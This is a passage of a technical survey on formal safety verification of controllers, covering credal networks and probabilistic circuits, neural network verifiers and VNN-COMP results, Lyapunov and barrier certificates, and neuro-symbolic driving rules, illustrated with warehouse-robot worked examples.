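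This method treats each table as either exactly known or completely unknown. Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska remove this restriction in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*. In a credal Bayesian network, each row of a table can vary within its own credal set, such as an interval around an estimate. The compiled circuit branches on causes first, so the weights at each sum node correspond to exactly one row. But several sum nodes can take their weights from the same row, and in any real environment those weights must match. Wijk and colleagues drop this requirement, which gives a credal SPN whose highest marginal probability can be computed in one pass. The credal SPN allows every environment that the original network allows, plus some impossible ones, so its maximum is at least as high as the network's.

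### A worked example

Suppose the engineers give the robot a more cautious rule. It brakes if both sensors report an obstacle, drives on if neither does, and calls a human operator if they disagree. The operator can handle calls from at most 40% of the aisles. In the old warehouse the sensors disagree with probability

0.4 × (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.34.

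For the new warehouse, the engineers know only that the probability of an obstacle lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and that the camera detects an obstacle with probability c between 0.5 and 0.7. The other probabilities stay the same.

If the circuit branches on the radar before the camera, the obstacle branch has two camera nodes, one for each radar reading. After an echo, disagreement means a silent camera, so the worst value is c = 0.5. After radar silence, it means an alarm, so the worst value is c = 0.7. The relaxed problem allows both at once:

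0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.41.

The bound exceeds 40%, so the engineers cannot approve the rule. If the circuit branches on the camera first, the obstacle branch has only one camera node, so c must take a single value. The worst choice is c = 0.5, which gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50 for the branch and 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.38 for the whole circuit. This is the true worst case, and it is below 40%, which proves that the operator can cope. Because the bound depends on the order, Wijk and colleagues try 30 orders and keep the lowest bound.

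For a missed obstacle, where neither sensor fires, both orders give the exact worst case, 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, because only one path through the circuit leads to this event. The old figure of 0.048 met the 5% limit, but the engineers can no longer guarantee meeting it in the new warehouse.

Wijk and colleagues prove that their looser bound, here 0.41, is the exact worst case for a network in which every table may depend on all variables earlier in the order. Since the radar comes first, the camera's detection rate may change with the radar reading. Fog that affects both sensors creates such a dependence, and the credal SPN built directly on the robot's original circuit could not represent it. An engineer who is concerned about fog should therefore use 0.41, provided the camera's detection rate stays between 0.5 and 0.7 whatever the radar reading is.

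If the camera's table is unknown, the camera cannot react to the radar, and obstacles keep their old probability of 0.4, the highest possible rate of disagreement is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. When the radar comes first, the one-pass method of Wang and colleagues returns 1. That value is correct if an attacker controls the camera and can observe the radar, because the attacker can make the two disagree every time.

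### Tightness and scaling

On a public collection of 960 queries about credal networks, an exact solver could answer 768 within 16 gigabytes of memory. For these, the upper bound of Wijk and colleagues was on average 0.0018 above the exact probability, and trying 30 orders reduced the average gap to 0.0015. Computing a single bound took 2 milliseconds, plus 6 for compilation, while the exact solver took 626 milliseconds. On the remaining 192 queries, none of the other methods tested could give a guarantee.

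Tightness is harder to judge on large networks, where nobody can compute the exact answer. Any choice of tables gives a lower bound on the worst case, so Wijk and colleagues search for tables that give a bad result, starting from the weights that produced the upper bound. On hepar2, a medical network with 70 variables, combined with a decision rule, the two bounds were 0.09 apart on average. The true worst case lies between them, and that range may be too wide for a requirement of a few per cent. Wang and colleagues found no gap on the same network when each table was either known or completely free. On a network for car insurance, their bounds differed by at most 0.016, although one of the sets covered about 10³⁶ changes.

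Compilation takes most of the computation, and the ordering requirement adds to it. For hepar2 with a rule that uses 12 inputs, the circuit grew from 8 million to 123 million elements when Wang and colleagues made it branch on causes first. Building it took 73 seconds, and each bound then took a few seconds at most. Engineers can reuse a fully ordered circuit for any choice of changeable tables, so they can test many scenarios after compiling once.

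For the insurance network, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict whether a customer's medical claims would be high. Under the original network, it missed high-cost customers in 2.5% of all cases. If customers can change or hide their driving history, the guaranteed upper bound is 7.2%, which is also the share of all customers with high costs. In the worst case, the classifier misses every one of them, because it predicts low costs for anyone without a driving history, whatever the other inputs are. If customers can also change their car model and its cushioning, the bound rises to 13.9%, partly because worse cushioning causes more expensive injuries. A test that only perturbed the classifier's inputs would miss this effect, because cushioning is not one of them.

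For these bounds, the circuit must represent the environment, but the decision rule can come from another source. Wang and colleagues require only that the rule be written as a logical circuit, so a small neural controller could receive the same guarantee as a probabilistic one. The largest rules in their reported tests had 16 inputs or fewer than a thousand logical elements, which is far smaller than a network that reads camera images. The guarantee also depends on the causal network. If dust in the new warehouse also weakens the radar, but the engineers have listed only the camera's table as changeable, the true rate of missed obstacles can exceed 0.075 even if the calculation is correct.

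## Verifying deep neural controllers

A safety proof for a controller requires a bound on the worst case, and computing exact marginals is only one way to get it. Verification tools for deep networks compute such bounds directly from the network's weights, without using probabilities. They have proved properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and of networks that stabilise a model of a small drone. Deep controllers with a few inputs can therefore have guarantees, but these become harder to obtain as the number of inputs grows.

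### Aircraft advisories as a test case

A verification problem consists of a network, a set B of inputs and a requirement on the output. B is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the requirement takes the form

F(x) > 0 for all x in B.

For a robot that must brake, F could be the network's score for "brake" minus its score for "drive on".

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the lowest of five outputs determines the turn advisory. In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and used it to check ten properties that these networks should have. One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.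 Checking a property took between seconds and days, and some checks did not finish.

The same properties are now a benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 competing tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. The fastest tools often needed about two seconds. Each refutation includes a specific encounter in which the network breaks the rule, so engineers learn about the fault before an aircraft flies with it.

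### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Their proof, like the one for MAP decisions in circuits without determinism, reduces from 3-satisfiability. It encodes the clauses of a formula with neurons, and VNN-COMP uses a set of test problems based on this encoding.

In one version of the construction, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes a hidden neuron. For the clause "X1 or X2 or not X3", the neuron computes

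max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which is 1 if the inputs violate the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Inputs that are neither 0 nor 1 would spoil this, because setting all of them to 0.5 satisfies any clause with three parts. Two more neurons per variable therefore compute

xᵢ − 2 max(0, xᵢ − 0.5),

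which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, adds up these values. Some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly if the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve all such formulas fast.

Robustness to changed inputs is also hard to check for general circuits, so they have no complexity advantage over ReLU networks here. The difficulty in practice depends on how far typical problems are from the worst case. Four tools in VNN-COMP 2026 solved all 100 formula problems, which had up to 100 variables.

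### Bounding a network with two neurons

Suppose that the robot's controller has one input x, a scaled sensor reading, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x + 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, x).

The margin by which "brake" beats "drive on" is

m = 0.6 − h₁ + 1.5h₂.

The sensor reads x = 0, where the margin is 0.1, so the robot brakes. The true value may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the robot would brake for every value in that range.

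The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which handles uncertain inputs in the same way as uncertain weights. The ranges are 0 to 1.5 for h₁ and 0 to 1 for h₂, and the worst combination gives

m ≥ 0.6 − 1.5 + 1.5 × 0 = −0.9.

This bound is sound but useless, because it combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with a value of h₂ that occurs only at x ≤ 0.

Linear relaxation keeps track of the connection between the neurons. Instead of a range, it encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If the sum z that enters a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

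αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The verifier works backwards from the output. A neuron with a negative weight gets its upper line, since a large value would hurt the margin, and a neuron with a positive weight gets its lower line. Here the upper line for h₁ is 0.75(x + 1) and the lower line for h₂ is αx, so

m ≥ 0.6 − 0.75(x + 1) + 1.5αx = −0.15 + (1.5α − 0.75)x.

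With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.15. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −0.9, no better than the interval method, so the slope is worth optimising.

The bound is still negative, so the verifier splits the input range in two, a method called branch and bound. For x between −1 and 0, h₂ is zero, the upper line for h₁ becomes 0.5(x + 1), and the margin is at least 0.1. For x between 0 and 1, both neurons are active, and the margin is exactly 0.1 + 0.5x, which is also at least 0.1. Together, these two bounds prove that the robot brakes for every x between −1 and 1.

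| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −0.9 | Unknown |
| Linear relaxation, best slope | −0.15 | Unknown |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 0.1 | Proved |

Splitting works because a curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range. Splitting also fixes more neurons in the on or off state, where the relaxation is exact.

α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, combines these steps on graphics processors. Its developers explain how to use it for control in a tutorial, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The program first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds for the whole box, and only then does it begin to split. One backward pass costs about as much as computing a gradient, and the program can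 process tens of thousands of boxes at once. It often splits along the input with the largest product of slope and width, since that input contributes most to the looseness of the bound.

The method handles any operation that fits between two planes, including sines, divisions and products as well as ReLUs. For example, if a ≥ l and b ≥ k, then (a − l)(b − k) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives the lower bound ab ≥ ka + lb − lk. The same calculation can therefore include both a robot's physics and its controller.

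Splitting the inputs becomes impractical when there are many of them, because the number of boxes grows exponentially. Dividing each input into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs, but 10³⁰⁷² for a small colour image with 3,072 values. For images, verifiers instead split on the state of individual neurons, but the number of combinations can also grow exponentially.

### The present scale

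VNN-COMP 2026 posed 3,618 problems on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on selected benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
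| Stability of a quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor scenes, moving camera | 5,376 | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

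Tools have solved all the control problems with up to six inputs, but their results on images are mixed. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. Tools can prove properties of VGG-16, the largest network, because the problems allow only slight changes to an image, which leave most neurons fixed on or off. By contrast, no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, as in the networks that Zhang and colleagues compiled into decision diagrams.

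Each ACAS Xu property covers a large range of aircraft encounters, whereas a typical image verification problem covers one photograph and slightly altered copies of it. A warehouse robot with a camera network verified this way would have a proof for each test image but none for the images its camera captures in the warehouse, unless it ran the verifier while driving.

### Following the controlled system over time

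The ACAS Xu proofs cover single advisories. For closed-loop safety, the verifier has to include the plant as well. If f gives the next state for a state x and a command u, and π is the controller, the closed loop is the single function

g(x) = f(x, π(x)).

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, computes a set that contains every state g can produce from it, and repeats this from the new set. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for every step the analysis covers.

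Errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose the robot is x metres from the centre of the aisle, with x between −1 and 1, and each command moves it halfway back to the centre, so g(x) = x − 0.5x. A verifier that computes separate ranges for the position and the command gets −1 to 1 and −0.5 to 0.5, and from these computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position. After ten steps, the range has grown to 58 metres either way, although the robot is within a millimetre of the centre. Linear relaxation of g as a whole avoids this, because the two terms combine to 0.5x before the verifier computes any range.

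With several state variables, boxes lose further precision. If the set of possible states turns by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest box around it can grow by 41% per step, or by a factor of 16 in eight steps, even though the set keeps its size. The verifier CORA therefore encloses the states in zonotopes, shapes such as slanted parallelograms that can turn with the set. Another tool, NNV, uses star sets, which can represent the output of a ReLU network exactly, though this takes more computation.

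Controllers that choose among a few fixed commands are especially hard to verify. If the enclosing set overlaps the border between "brake" and "drive on", the verifier has to track both commands from then on, and a slightly loose set overlaps more borders than an exact one.

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for networks that act as feedback controllers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the plant is typically described with differential equations or with hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. In 2025, five tools competed on 12 benchmarks. VNN-COMP had 25 that year, so closed-loop verification is the smaller field.

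### Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps, but a warehouse robot may run all day. A Lyapunov function V lets a single check cover all future steps. It assigns each state a number, much like an energy, that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ, the system must approach the target.

The reduction usually holds only in some region around the target, and verifiers work on boxes, so Li and colleagues combine the two. For a box B and an energy level ρ, the verifier has to prove for every x in B that

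either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

If a state in B has energy below ρ, the condition ensures that the next state is also in B and has less energy. The same argument applies to every later state, so all states in B with energy below ρ belong to the region of attraction, the set of starting points from which the system reaches the target.

Suppose that the floor slopes away from the centre of the aisle, so that the robot's offset after one step is g(x) = 0.5x + x³. With V(x) = x²,

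V(g(x)) = (0.5 + x²)² V(x).

If x² is below 0.4, the factor is at most 0.9² = 0.81. The condition therefore holds on the box from −1 to 1 with ρ = 0.4 and κ = 0.19, and the robot returns to the centre from any offset below 0.63 metres. From 0.8 metres, the next offset is 0.91 metres and the robot drifts away. The true limit is 0.71 metres, so the certified region lies inside the real one.

The same function can also account for disturbances. If bumps in the floor add at most ν to the energy at each step, a state with energy up to ρ leads to one with energy up to (1 − κ)ρ + ν. This is at most ρ if ν ≤ κρ, where κρ is 0.076 for the robot. The robot then stays in the region, provided the bumps do not push it out of the box, but it may never settle exactly at the centre.

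Close to the target, both sides of the condition approach zero, so even a very tight bound leaves a small gap that prevents a proof. The tutorial either allows a tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶, or excludes a small region around the target. In continuous time, excluding the region gives a slightly weaker guarantee that the system enters the region after a finite time and stays there.

The tutorial's examples are programming templates for small systems. One bounds the next state of a learned plant model with one state variable. Others check a Lyapunov function for two state variables, including one for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with self-sustaining oscillations. The quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP is a better measure of what is possible. It has six state variables, and each of its 80 problems concerns the states between two energy levels. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck,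 solved all 80, with an average time limit of about half a minute per problem. No other tool proved any of the 68 properties that hold.

### Barrier certificates

Stability is not always the requirement. The robot mainly has to avoid hitting things, and for that it needs a barrier function h, which is non-negative on a set of safe states. If h can never fall below zero, the system can never leave the set. A sufficient condition is that the rate of change of h satisfies

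dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0,

for some positive constant α. It allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero.

For a robot at distance p from an obstacle, moving at speed v and able to decelerate at up to 1 m/s², a natural choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

h = p − v²/2.

If the controller decelerates at rate a, then dh/dt = −v + va. With α = 1, the condition becomes

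a ≥ 1 − h/v.

At 2 m/s and a distance of 4 metres, h is 2 and the robot need not brake yet. At 3 metres it must decelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 2 metres it must brake fully. A neural controller π(p, v) is safe if it always commands at least this much, which means

vπ(p, v) − v + p − v²/2 ≥ 0 for all p and v with h ≥ 0.

This verification problem has two inputs, and current tools routinely solve problems of this kind. The robot that first detected an obstacle at 1.5 metres while moving at 2 m/s had h = −0.5, so it was already outside the safe set and no controller could have been certified as safe from that state.

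VNN-COMP includes certificates of this type for control tasks with two to six state variables, some with nonlinear dynamics. The verifier has to show that, for every state in a bounded space, the certificate respects the safety constraint and the system never leaves the certified set. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 problems and found that half of the certificates were invalid. A trained network that looks like a barrier function may not be one, and checking it takes little compute for systems of this size.

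### Training a controller together with its certificate

Researchers must first find V or h, and they often do this by training a second network at the same time as the controller. Testing on random states isn't enough, because a single state that violates the condition invalidates the certificate. One approach, counterexample-guided synthesis, searches for such states, adds them to the training data and trains again. Li and colleagues note that this approach usually needs a carefully chosen starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify. The search can stop finding counterexamples while the verifier's bounds are still too loose for a proof.

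Certified training adjusts a network's weights to raise the lower bound on F. Linear relaxation consists of ordinary matrix operations, so a program can compute how the bound changes with each weight. For a controller, the training algorithm divides the state space into boxes and penalises every box with a negative lower bound. If further training fails to raise the bound for some box, the algorithm splits that box. Li and colleagues report that, on a quadrotor model, the resulting network was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The networks in the quadrotor benchmark were trained by the same method, so the benchmark results describe controllers built for verification, not controllers in general.

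For image classifiers, certified training clearly lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six recent networks, each trained to resist changes of up to a stated amount in every colour value (on a scale of 0 to 255). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds per image, that no allowed change alters the answer.

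| Dataset | Allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

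Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Making a network resistant to pixel changes of 2 levels lowers its accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, and making it resistant to changes of 8 levels, which a person would barely notice, lowers it by more than thirty. Part of this drop in accuracy comes from the method, because training against a loose bound also penalises harmless weights.

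The timeouts make it hard to compare networks. On CIFAR-10 with a change of 2, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. If the property held in every check that timed out, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one, reversing their order. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 of these checks, weighted towards the hard ones, and the best tool solved 38.

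### Rewriting a controller as a decision tree

A controller can be easier to verify in one representation than in another. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert ReLU networks that choose among a few commands into decision trees that make exactly the same choices. The verifier can then work on the tree while the network still runs on the device.

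Each internal node of the tree compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. The algorithm starts with all possible inputs at the root and proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for the first neuron that is on for some of the inputs that reach the current node and off for others, and splits the inputs accordingly.
2. Once all neurons have a fixed state, the scores are linear functions of the input. If more than one command can still win, the algorithm splits on the difference between two scores.
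3. If only one command can win, the node becomes a leaf with that command.

The tree omits branches that no input can reach. In the controller with two neurons, h₂ is on only for x above 0 and h₁ is off only for x up to −0.5, so h₂ is never on while h₁ is off. Two neurons have four possible on/off patterns, but the tree has only three leaves, and all three output "brake" for x between −1 and 1.

The tree can be much smaller than the number of neuron on/off patterns suggests when there are few inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer switches along a straight line. Sixteen lines divide a plane into at most 137 regions, so 16 neurons can produce at most 137 of their 65,536 conceivable patterns. Chang and colleagues prove that the size of the tree is polynomial in the width of the widest hidden layer, whereas earlier exact conversions could grow exponentially. More inputs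 make the tree bigger. With four inputs, the limit for 16 neurons rises to 2,517 regions.

They tested the conversion on two standard control problems. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and in CartPole, a moving cart balances a pole. Closed-loop verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network for MountainCar, and up to twice as fast for CartPole. MountainCar has two state variables and CartPole has four, which may explain part of the difference. Because the tree and the network compute the same function, the speed-up comes entirely from the tree's structure, which makes the borders between commands explicit. A verifier that works on the network has to approximate those borders.

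Compilation into decision diagrams involves the same trade-off. A small deep controller can be converted into a form that is easy to analyse, which weakens any simple contrast between circuits and deep networks.

### Cameras

Nearly all closed-loop proofs assume that the controller knows the state, such as the robot's distance to an obstacle. If the robot has to estimate that distance from camera images, the proof must cover every image the camera could produce in each state, and nobody has a formula for that set.

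One approach replaces the camera with a generative network. In the aircraft taxiing benchmark, a generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that describe the surroundings, into an image, and the controller steers by that image. The two networks together have only four inputs, so a verifier can divide the input space into small regions. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they exclude wet runways if it never learned to generate them.

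Another approach is to verify small camera movements directly. In the benchmark on indoor scenes, the verifier must show that a classifier recognises an object from every camera position within a given range. The tools do well, but the ranges are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers a hundredth of a millimetre in five microseconds. Some researchers add logical rules about the scene to verified driving perception. These rules constrain the network's outputs but don't enlarge the ranges.

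### Plant models and rounding errors

A closed-loop proof holds only for the plant model it uses. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a quadrotor benchmark in which a small ReLU network, trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion, replaces the equations of physics. This makes the problem easier for verification tools, but the proof then applies to the learned model. To extend it to the equations, an engineer would have to bound the difference between the two and treat it as a disturbance. The equations themselves only approximate a real quadrotor with worn rotors in gusty air.

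Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the controller rounds them. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. In 2026 the organisers responded by giving full points for a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but they did not count it as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

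The results suggest that such cases occur in control problems. On a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted 16, while Vibecheck refuted 17, so the two tools must have disagreed about at least one property. Neither lost points for it. An engineer can guard against this by requiring a margin well above the rounding error. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

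Verifiers can also contain bugs, even when their algorithms are sound. The organisers marked 94 answers by NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one by α,β-CROWN as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples. Vibecheck had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Agreement among several tools gives only partial protection if they share methods. Ladner and colleagues want every tool eventually to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

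## Neural perception feeding a probabilistic circuit

Rules about traffic or warehouses refer to symbols such as "red light" or "car in front", but a camera outputs hundreds of thousands of pixel values. In a hybrid design, neural networks turn the image into a probability for each symbol, and a circuit combines these probabilities according to logical rules or a learned distribution. The rules can expose mistakes that a network makes on its own. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes a road scene in which a detector labelled one traffic light both red and green.

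The perception networks in such a system are as hard to verify as any other network that processes camera images. The probabilistic circuit makes exact inference possible in the rest of the system. This removes one obstacle to certifying the whole system, but certification still requires searching for the worst case.

### A driving rule as a circuit

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) studies a vehicle with two networks that receive the same dashcam image. One estimates the probability of a red light and of a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and must always either brake or accelerate, but not both.

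Weighted model counting gives the probability that the rule holds. The weight of each combination of symbols is the product of their probabilities, which treats the symbols as independent given the image. Braking is always allowed, so the four combinations with braking contribute the full probability of "brake". Accelerating is allowed only if there is neither a red light nor a car. This gives

P(rule holds) = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car).

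If the networks output 0.7 for "brake", 0.3 for "accelerate", 0.6 for "red" and 0.8 for "car", the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

With n symbols there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and weighted model counting is #P-hard in general. Manginas and colleagues therefore compile the rule once into a sentential decision diagram. They then replace each "and" with a multiplication and each "or" with an addition, which turns the diagram into an arithmetic circuit that needs only one pass per image.

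An image counts as robust if the probability that the rule holds stays above 0.5 for every allowed change to the pixels. This is a weak requirement. Suppose the networks output 0.55 for "accelerate", 0.9 for "red" and 0 for "car". The probability that the rule holds is then 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.505, just above the threshold. But a vehicle that carries out the more probable command would accelerate even though the probability of a red light is 0.9.

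### Why compilation does not make the worst case easy

Suppose a verifier has already computed a range for each network output: 0.6 to 0.9 for "brake", 0.1 to 0.4 for "accelerate", 0.3 to 0.4 for "red" and 0.1 to 0.2 for "car". Interval arithmetic takes the lowest value of every term and gives a lower bound of

0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648.

No image can produce this value, because the probabilities of braking and accelerating add up to one. If "brake" is 0.6, "accelerate" must be 0.4, and the true minimum is

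0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.792.

If the engineers required a probability of at least 0.75, interval arithmetic would wrongly fail to certify this image. Its upper bound is 1.152, which is not a possible probability.

The upward pass for credal SPNs avoids this error because it treats "brake" and "accelerate" as the two weights of one sum node, which must add up to one. Its bounds can still be loose if a symbol appears in several places, as the camera's detection rate did in the warehouse example. Suppose two cameras report an obstacle with probabilities p and q, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want the probability that they disagree, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. A circuit that branches on the first camera uses q in one branch and 1 − q in the other.

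| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | Credal pass | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving rule holds | 0.648 to 1.152 | 0.792 to 0.963 | 0.792 to 0.963 |
| Two cameras disagree | 0.32 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

The true range can be found because the circuit computes a multilinear polynomial, in which no variable is multiplied by itself. If all symbol probabilities but one are fixed, the output is linear in the remaining one, so its minimum lies at an end of that probability's range. Applying this to each symbol in turn shows that the minimum over the box lies at one of its corners. With n two-valued symbols there are 2ⁿ corners, and the circuit evaluates each in one pass.

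For the driving rule, the right corner is obvious because more braking always helps and a higher probability of a red light or a car always hurts. In the example with two cameras, a higher q raises the result if p is below 0.5 and lowers it if p is above 0.5, so the best choice for one symbol depends on the others. In general, finding the right corner is NP-hard even after compilation. If some symbols can have any probability from 0 to 1 and the others have fixed probabilities, finding the highest value means setting each symbol in the first group to true or false while summing over the second group. This is a marginal MAP query, which is NP-hard even for deterministic circuits.

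Without compilation, the problem is harder still, because evaluating even one corner requires weighted model counting. The published version of the paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), states that a decision version of the core computation is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine search with counting.

Exact inference is still a precondition for a fast general check, as Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proved in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*. They showed that checking how far a probability can move is at least as hard as estimating the probability itself. Let Z₁ be the total weight of the outcomes in which an event occurs and Z₀ the total weight of the others. Multiplying the weight of the first group by e^β changes the event's probability to

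e^β Z₁/(Z₀ + e^β Z₁).

A small change in β has the greatest effect when this probability is 1/2, which happens at e^β = Z₀/Z₁. With a fast robustness checker, one could search for this β and use it to calculate Z₀/Z₁ and then the original probability. A reasoning component without tractable inference therefore cannot have a fast robustness check that works in general.

### Bounds from pixels to rules

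Since exact bounds require too much computation, Manginas and colleagues attach the compiled circuit to the networks as extra layers. The circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so an existing neural network verifier can process the whole system as one graph. They use interval bound propagation in all their experiments.

They measured how much precision this loses on a task with an adjustable circuit. A network reads several images of handwritten digits, and a circuit computes the probability of each possible sum. The comparison method uses the same interval bounds for the network but passes them through the circuit exactly, with an optimisation solver. The table gives the share of test cases for which each method certified the correct sum when every pixel value could change by up to 0.001.

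| Digits to add | Exact bounds through the circuit | Interval bounds through the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The solver gained less than two percentage points even with five digits. Most of the decline down the table comes from the network. If a verifier could certify each digit separately about 95% of the time, it could certify all five in about 78% of cases.

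The difference in running time was much larger. With pixel changes of up to 0.01 and five or six digits, the solver did not finish any case in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, took 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone. Exact reasoning about the circuit was therefore not worth the extra time in this task, at least for small pixel changes.

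For the driving rule, Manginas and colleagues used ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 dashcam videos with labelled road users and logical requirements. They took a frame every two seconds and kept 3,143 frames in which the vehicle's behaviour obeyed the rule. They trained two six-layer networks on 80% of these frames and tested them on the rest. The network that detects red lights and cars was 97.2% accurate, and the one that selects the action was 96.3% accurate.

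| Largest change to a pixel value | Certified share of test frames |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each check took about 0.09 seconds, so a computer of similar speed could check roughly ten frames a second while the vehicle drives. But the certified changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one step on a camera's usual 256-level scale is about 0.004, and the largest change in the table is a quarter of that. A difference of one colour level in the recorded image would therefore fall outside every certificate.

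Interval bounds can fail to prove a true property, so a certified share of zero does not mean that changes of 0.001 make the system break the rule. The loose bounds must come mainly from the networks, because the circuit is tiny in this example and the exact solver gave nearly identical results. Manginas and colleagues expect certified training of the networks to let them verify substantially larger changes.

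### Does a circuit add fragility of its own?

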